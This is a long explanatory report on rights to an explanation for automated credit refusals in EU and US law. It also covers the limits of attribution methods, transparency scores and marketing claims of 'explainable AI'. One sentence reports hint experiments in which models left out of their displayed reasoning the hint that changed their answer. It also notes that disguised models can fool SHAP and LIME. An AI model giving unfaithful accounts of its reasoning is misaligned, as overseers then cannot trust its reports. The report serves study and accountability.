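A refused borrower in the EU may soon be able to choose between three rights to an explanation, under the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. EU countries must apply the Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), through their own laws from 20 November 2026.

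| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
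| Who must explain | the company that makes the decision or calculates the score | the organisation that uses the system and makes the decision | the lender |
| What it must explain | the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |

For loans, the directive applies most broadly. The credit assessment only has to "involve" automated processing, according to the text published by Lawplayer. A bank can't avoid the duty by having a loan officer make the final decision, although doing so might mean the GDPR rule doesn't apply. The borrower can also give her view and ask the lender to review its decision. But the directive covers consumer credit, so it would probably not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract.

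*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* doesn't require the decision to be solely automated either. It covers more than lending, since the list of high-risk systems also includes some used in areas such as employment. But it applies only to AI systems. If a person wrote all of a scorecard's rules by hand, the scorecard would probably fall outside the Act, though the other two laws could still apply.

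Article 86 could also bring back the problem from the SCHUFA case. It puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the AI system, which may have bought the system and know little about how it works. The Act should help by requiring suppliers to provide instructions that include guidance on interpreting the output. A bank can also describe a system's role ("we refuse anyone who scores below 600") without knowing how the score is calculated. This would satisfy some of the article's wording, but it wouldn't tell an applicant why she had scored 580.

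BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the right to an explanation. Its interpretation matches the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case, but that case was about the GDPR, and judges may not read "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 as generously.

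Article 86 of the AI Act may add little in credit cases, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In an opinion piece written before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, though it still expected the article to be useful. The CJEU has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain one. Article 86 is therefore likely to matter most when a person makes the final decision and no other law requires an explanation.

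The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to credit scoring. But the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the amended text, places the right in a separate chapter on monitoring and enforcement. An applicant could argue that the right has applied since 2 August 2026, like most of the Act. The bank could reply that a right about high-risk systems has no effect until the rules that define them apply.

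### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before deep networks were in use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a rejected applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a computer or a person made the decision.

A lender that rejects an applicant must give the principal reasons. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it would look odd to the applicant.

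The commentary also suggests how to get from a score to a list of reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for a reference group, then reports the factors where she falls furthest short. The group can be the applicants who only just passed, or all applicants. In this made-up example, the lender requires 60 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
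|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 18 | none | 22 | 2 |
| Payment history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Debt | 5 | 12 | 7 | 21 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 11 | none | 14 | none |
| Total | 50 | 61 | | 78 | |

The applicant's main problem is her payment history if the lender compares her with people who just passed, and her debt if it compares her with everyone. A letter that gives two or more reasons would mention both, so the choice of comparison matters less here than it might with 30 factors, some of which the letter would leave out.

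The reference group does the same job as the baseline in SHAP. On a scorecard, an input's SHAP score relative to a group's average is the applicant's points for that input minus the group's average points, so SHAP and Regulation B's method give the same shortfalls. SHAP is therefore an obvious choice for a lender that replaces its scorecard with a network. The lender can calculate the SHAP scores, take the most negative ones and turn them into phrases such as "too much debt".

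The resemblance is weaker for a network, because the inputs interact. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that an input can then get a nonzero SHAP score even though it made no difference to the applicant's decision. A lender that relied on the SHAP ranking might therefore list a false reason or omit a real one. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a rejection, but there is no agreed way to identify them in a network.

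The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate they are, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as a reason.

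Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders still couldn't give false or empty reasons if a circular were withdrawn, though they might worry less about enforcement.

American applicants get less than the European rulings promise in one respect, because the commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender may list "length of residence" without telling an applicant that she hasn't lived at her address long enough, or how much longer she would need. However, she doesn't have to show that the decision was automated, and she often gets the reasons without asking.

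### Whether the tools can do what the law asks

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared the demands of several areas of European law, including data protection and product safety. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet any of these needs. The biggest gaps were in correctness (also called faithfulness) and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

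Sovrano and colleagues tried to help companies choose among explanation methods. They selected ten from more than 100 in 30 survey papers and rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations). They then determined which properties each relevant article of the AI Act required, and combined these requirements with the ratings to give each method a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each article.

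The individual scores conflict with the CJEU's suggestion for CK. DiCE, the counterfactual method in the list, scored 1 out of 5 for stability because it starts from random points and can produce different answers. An applicant who asked twice could be told first to reduce her debt and then to increase her income. Both answers could be true, but she would have reason to wonder what the bank was hiding. SHAP scored 4 for stability, but it doesn't directly show what would have changed the result.

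The scores for resistance to manipulation, 4 for SHAP and 1 for LIME, look too far apart, because the disguised models that Slack and colleagues built usually fooled SHAP as well as LIME. This doesn't strictly contradict the scores, since Sovrano and colleagues define the property in terms of misleading inputs, not disguised models. But a regulator dealing with a dishonest bank would have to worry about disguised models, and might trust SHAP too much because of its score of 4.

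Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high compliance score doesn't prove compliance. No such score could, because the law requires information that a person can understand and use, rather than any particular method. A list of SHAP scores could fail that test even if every number was correct. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately leave out the step of turning a method's output into an explanation suited to its readers, because that step depends so much on the setting. Much of the argument in CK's case was about that step.

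These methods also have a more basic limit for someone who wants to contest a refusal. They describe what the model did, which can't by itself show that the refusal was a mistake.

An explanation can still give a rejected applicant grounds for a challenge if it reveals that the bank used false data or information it shouldn't have used, such as her sex. But she doesn't need SHAP to find a debt in her file that isn't hers, because the GDPR already gives her the right to see her data and have mistakes corrected. OQ was trying to get mistakes corrected when she asked SCHUFA to erase some entries.

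### Whether explanations make people feel too safe

Some critics think requiring explanations could do harm, because an explanation that shows very little may still reassure a company, a regulator or an applicant. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this argument about medicine in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argued that current explanation methods can't support decisions about individual patients, cautioned against requiring their use, and recommended testing models thoroughly on new patients instead.

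This argument is strong for doctors, who mainly need to know whether a diagnosis is right. A model's record on thousands of similar patients is better evidence of that than a heat map. In the pneumonia trial, heat maps that exposed the biased models' faults did little to stop clinicians from following those models.

The argument for relying on average accuracy is weaker for people like CK. A credit agency could show that its scores were right 95% of the time and still have no answer for someone who suspected she was in the other 5%. Measuring average accuracy also wouldn't have revealed that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a good score while its actual assessment had counted against her. She needed information about her own case, and she could demand it only through a legal right.

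Martens and colleagues warn in "Beware of 'Explanations' of AI" that bad explanations can lead to wrong decisions, manipulation and breaches of privacy, though they don't reject explanations themselves. CK's case shows how a breach of privacy could happen, since the expert's plan for checking her explanation involved disclosing a year of other people's scores. The paper argues that what makes an explanation good depends on who needs it and for what, which is also the main lesson of these laws.

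The danger of false reassurance is greatest when the company that makes the decision also writes the explanation and nobody compares the two. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets lets a regulator or judge see the real calculation, but only after someone has complained and the company has claimed secrecy. An applicant who receives a believable letter has little reason to complain. Regulators could find more misleading explanations by asking banks for a random sample of refusal letters and rerunning the applications, changing only the factors each letter gave as reasons.

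## "Explainable AI" in company names and marketing

A bank shopping for a credit model can't make a company reveal how it calculated a score, as a judge can, so it relies mostly on what sellers publish about their products. Many sellers call their products explainable, interpretable or transparent, but NIST and the Royal Society don't define these words the same way. The field's abbreviation, XAI, can also cause confusion because it was the name of a well-known AI company for about three years.

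### The company called xAI

Elon Musk and Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada in March 2023. Musk presented it as xAI that July, with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) described a founding team of 12 men, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind, and an adviser who ran the Center for AI Safety. Their account doesn't mention explainable AI. The mission doesn't imply it either, since an AI system could help physicists understand the universe and still be a black box.

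The company never officially said what the name stood for. The nearest thing to an answer is in a document that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, filed on 5 September 2025 to persuade shareholders to approve his pay. It lists "eXploratory Artificial Intelligence or 'xAI'" among his achievements. According to The Hans India's *Tesla Filing Accidentally Hints at Real Meaning Behind Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), that phrase appears nowhere on xAI's website or in its incorporation papers, lawsuits or securities filings. Neither company replied when asked whether it was the real meaning.

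*Tesla accidentally reveals xAI's meaning* (Nigam, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that academics use "XAI" for both "explainable AI" and "exploratory AI", and that there is no evidence Musk's company xAI took its name from either. The company's chatbot, Grok, had used the phrase "exploratory AI" in several posts, but a chatbot's text is poor evidence of why its maker chose a name. Musk's liking for the letter X may be enough to explain the name. He has also used the letter for SpaceX, Tesla's Model X, the social network X and one of his sons.

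No public evidence shows that xAI claimed its name meant explainable AI, so the name is confusing but not a false claim. Most search engines ignore capital letters and treat "xAI" and "XAI" as the same term, and readers could easily mistake a headline such as "xAI comes last for transparency" for a finding about the research field.

The company no longer uses the name xAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it became SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026) reports that Grok also moved to the new brand. On 4 October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* quotes his reason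 as "No more AI. SI, it's better". Three years of articles and datasets still use the old name, so people will continue to confuse the company with explainable AI.

### How much the company disclosed

Researchers have measured xAI's openness, which can't be inferred from its name. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. xAI, included for the first time, scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place with the image-generation company Midjourney. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

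| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

xAI may have scored low partly because it did not submit a report on its own practices, as the researchers had asked companies to do. Companies that submitted reports scored considerably higher. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for xAI and five other companies, including Anthropic, which still finished in the middle group.

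xAI did no worse than its larger rivals on some basic questions. The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture: xAI, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI.

Wan and colleagues also report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, nearly back to its 2023 level of 37. Part of the fall came from changes to the index. Four companies joined in 2025, with scores of 14, 14, 26 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. The researchers also replaced many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

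The index measures disclosure rather than explanation. Its indicators include the main sources of training data, the water used in training, and the protection of whistleblowers. None of them covers whether anybody receives a reason for a model's output. The closest is whether users can see the "intermediate tokens", which include a model's chain of thought. A company could therefore score 99 with a model that nobody can explain, while a lender with a perfectly readable scorecard would do badly if it kept its data, costs and customers secret.

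Earlier editions were probably a little more useful to people affected by a decision, such as a user whose account had been suspended. They had indicators on whether a company justified its actions when it enforced its usage policy, and whether users could appeal. The 2025 edition replaced these with indicators on how often companies enforce the policy and how it varies between regions.

The index's findings on model testing are relevant to explanation claims. Wan and colleagues found that companies often said little about how they tested their models and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. If a seller advertised that its explanations were "95% faithful", a bank would need these same details to judge whether the figure was meaningful.

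The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. This may explain their scores, since a bank's lawyers ask questions before they sign a contract, while a person who downloads a chatbot rarely asks any. Wan and colleagues, however, mostly attribute the differences between companies to how much each one prioritizes transparency, and say outside pressure plays little part.

### What a customer gets for the word

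The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual industry report from Stanford University's HAI institute, defines explainability as the ability to give an "understandable, context-appropriate rationale for system outputs", including the main factors behind a decision. Like the four definitions that Leue and colleagues compared, this one doesn't explicitly require the rationale to be true, so a product could satisfy its wording with a plausible but false rationale.

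The AI Index also reports that the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability doesn't exist. Nobody can look up whether the products on sale this year are easier to understand than those of five years ago. A count of how many sellers use the word would not settle this, because they use it for very different things:

| What the customer receives | What it can establish | What the customer still doesn't know |
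|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores for an undisclosed model | how one method divided up the credit among the inputs | whether those inputs decided the case |
| Links to sources | whether a source supports the answer | whether the model used that source |
| Displayed reasoning text | what the model wrote, if the text is complete | what influenced the model without being mentioned |
| An activity log | what the system did, and when | why it did it |
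| A model whose calculation people can follow | how the inputs led to the output | whether the inputs were correct and the prediction is any good |

"Explainable" products for banks and insurers usually provide attribution scores. The AI Index illustrates explainability with an imaginary fraud detector that "surfaces the top contributing features and a brief rationale" for each alert, where "features" means input variables. If the seller keeps the model secret, the customer can't check the scores against the calculation. The customer can still test them if the seller allows it to change an application and run it again, so a bank should ask for that access before asking for more charts.

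Chatbots that search the web now commonly link to sources. The AI Index's entry on factuality gives the example of a hypothetical company that provides users with "confidence indicators and citations" so that they can judge an answer's reliability. Like the highlighted path through the maze, a link lets people check an answer without having to work it out themselves. But a system can also write an answer first and look for a supporting page afterwards. The page may show that the answer is right even though the system didn't use it to produce the answer. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know a drug's maximum dose, but an applicant who wants to know what counted against her needs to see what the system actually used.

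Displayed reasoning is the only item in the table that the transparency index counts. A company gets the point for making the text available, whether or not the text is faithful to how the model reached its answer. In the hint experiments, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer, and some companies show only a summary of the text.

An activity log lists the files an AI agent opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. The AI Index places logs under transparency and auditability, and gives the example of a city that uses a model to decide which premises to inspect first. The city "keeps versioned training scripts and logs" so that its auditors can replay important decisions. An auditor can also change one entry, such as a restaurant's postcode, and see whether the restaurant moves down the list, whereas replaying the decision unchanged only confirms what happened.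 A good log can therefore help explain a decision better than many products that advertise explanations.

An inherently interpretable model, one that people can follow, gives the most complete explanation, but only to people who can see it. For example, a software company might sell a bank a readable scorecard under a contract that forbids the bank to publish it. The loan officer could then follow how the model scores an application, while the model would remain a black box to the applicant. The company could still truthfully advertise the scorecard as "fully transparent" without saying who is allowed to see it.

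Companies also advertise their policies and the standards they follow. According to the AI Index, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. When asked which rules influenced them, 36% of businesses named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33% named NIST's framework. These may well improve how a company works, but a company can follow a management standard carefully and still give the wrong reason in a refusal letter, because the standard covers matters such as who is responsible for a system and how the company reviews its risks.

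### Sellers that do research

Some companies offer more than a label. Julius Adebayo, who led the tests that scrambled networks and planted tags in X-rays, later co-founded Guide Labs, a startup that aims to build models that are interpretable by design. It applies the approach Rudin recommends to language models, an area where no known readable model can compete (see the section on accuracy).

One way to build such a model is to make it pass its internal activity through a layer of named concepts before it produces a word. A user could then see that "late payment" had contributed to an answer. Three checks would show how much this explains:

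- Switching a concept off should change the outputs that supposedly depend on it.
- Each concept should respond to what its name says and to little else. Sparse autoencoders often failed here.
- Little information should get around the layer. If the model also has a channel for things that nobody has named, the real reason may travel through that.

Customers are most likely to forget the third check. Suppose the named concepts account for 90% of a model's accuracy. The rest might come from harmless details about grammar, or it might come partly from the applicant's postcode, and a customer can't tell which from the 90% figure.

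Goodfire, where Cammarata works, offers research on models that other companies have trained. His essay contains specific claims that outsiders can test, which is more than most sellers provide. But anyone buying a product because of the essay would have to ask what Goodfire has shown about that product.

Credit-scoring firms have the longest practice at giving reasons, because American law has required lenders to give them for decades. Anyone who has a scorecard's points can check the reasons. In the earlier example of a refusal letter, the applicant had 50 points and needed 60. Raising her payment history to the average of people who barely passed adds 10 points, and she gets the loan. Raising her debt score to their average instead adds only 7, and she is still refused. Of the two, only payment history was enough to explain the refusal by this standard.

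A firm that sells a network with SHAP scores could run the same check on every refusal and publish the result. If changing the first reason in the letter reversed 85% of refusals, a bank would know that the first reason was usually enough to change the decision. It could then examine the other 15%, where the refusal had several causes or the letter named the wrong one. The check takes little computing time because it needs only one extra run of the model per applicant.

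A dishonest firm could still choose reasons that pass, as with the cherry-picked counterfactuals described earlier, so an auditor would also have to rerun applications, changing only the applicant's sex.

### When an exaggerated claim breaks the law

AI washing means overstating what a company's AI is or does. The United States has no special law against it, so regulators use the ordinary rules on deception. Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about anything important. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

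The early cases involved fairly simple claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the commission found that it couldn't do this. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests had found the tool only 53% accurate on ordinary text.

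A 2024 Texas case was more relevant to explainability because it concerned what a measurement meant. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a rate of severe hallucinations (made-up statements) below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in future advertising. Advertised faithfulness scores would need the same explanation, since researchers calculate them in several ways and the results can differ widely.

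The advertising industry also polices itself. In April 2025 its US review body, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that a set of AI features was "available now", because some of them weren't. The division can't fine anyone, but it can refer a company that ignores its recommendations to the FTC.

These cases were about whether a company had the AI it described, how accurate a product was, or whether customers could use it yet. None was about explainability. The claims in these cases are easier to prove or disprove than claims about explainability, because an investigator can find out that a machine-learning system doesn't exist, or run a detector on a thousand texts and count its mistakes.

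An investigator would find it much harder to challenge the word "explainable". A seller accused of misusing it could point to the first of NIST's four principles, under which a system counts as giving an explanation even if its reasons are wrong. The seller could also say it had only meant to help loan officers understand the product. Courts also tend to excuse vague praise that no sensible buyer would treat as fact, and they might see "transparent AI you can trust" that way.

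More specific wording would be riskier for the seller. "Our letters give the main reason for every refusal" is a factual claim, and somebody could test it by changing the stated factor in each application and running the applications again. A seller that had never run such a test would struggle to show evidence for the claim. This gives a cautious marketing department a reason to keep its claims vague, and a bank a reason to ask for the specific version in the contract.

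A lender that gives applicants false reasons for its decisions faces a greater legal risk under American credit rules and European data protection law. Both apply regardless of how the software was marketed, so the lender cannot use its supplier's claims as a defense.

A deception case against the name xAI would be weak under any of these rules. A regulator would have to show that customers took the "x" as a promise about the product and that this affected what they did. People who had never heard of the research field could hardly have been misled this way.

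### Five questions for one product claim

A buyer can learn a lot by asking what a product explains, to whom, by what method, how the seller tested the explanations for faithfulness, and whether they helped anyone. The AI Index's imaginary fraud detector is a good test case because it resembles products that companies sell. It gives investigators its main factors and a short rationale, and it gives merchants a plain-language explanation of why it flagged a payment and what they can do about it.

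Each explanation covers a single alert, so an investigator learns why the system stopped a particular payment but nothing about the frauds it lets through. If the system is bad at spotting stolen gift cards, she can't tell from the alerts, because the payments it misses never reach her.

The explanations go to investigators and merchants, but not to the customer whose card was declined, who may be the person most affected. She will have to ask the merchant, who has only the explanation written for merchants.

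The description doesn't name a method, and a different method could give a different explanation. Suppose a nurse buys a £900 laptop at 3 a.m., after a late shift. If the tool uses SHAP and compares her payment with the average customer's, the time of day may come out as the main reason for the alert. If it compares the payment with her own past purchases, the time may score almost nothing, because she often shops at that hour, and the price will come first. The plain-language rationale could also come from a language model that rewrites the scores, in which case someone has to check that it copied them correctly.

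To test faithfulness, the seller could take a random sample of alerts, replace the factors named in each one with ordinary values, and count how many alerts disappear. It should do the same with factors the tool didn't name. If changing the unnamed factors makes just as many alerts disappear, the tool isn't picking out the ones that matter. The seller should also report how often the written rationale mentions something that isn't in the scores.

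Whether the tool helps investigators is a question for a trial, with one group seeing plain alerts and another seeing the explanations as well. Suppose each group gets the same 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real frauds:

| | Alerts only | Alerts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Honest payments blocked, out of 900 | 200 | 300 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 790 | 695 |

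With these made-up figures, the seller could truthfully advertise that explanations helped investigators catch more fraud, without mentioning that another 100 honest customers had their payments refused. A bank could still prefer the second column, since blocking a fraud may be worth more than avoiding a false alarm, but it would need both rows to decide.

For merchants, the useful measure is whether those who follow the advice have fewer honest payments blocked afterwards. This also needs a comparison group, because a merchant who has just had an unusually bad month will probably do better the next month anyway. Fraudsters can open merchant accounts too, and a precise explanation of why a payment failed would help them get the next one through. The seller may therefore withhold some of the true reasons from merchants, in which case it shouldn't claim to give them a full explanation.
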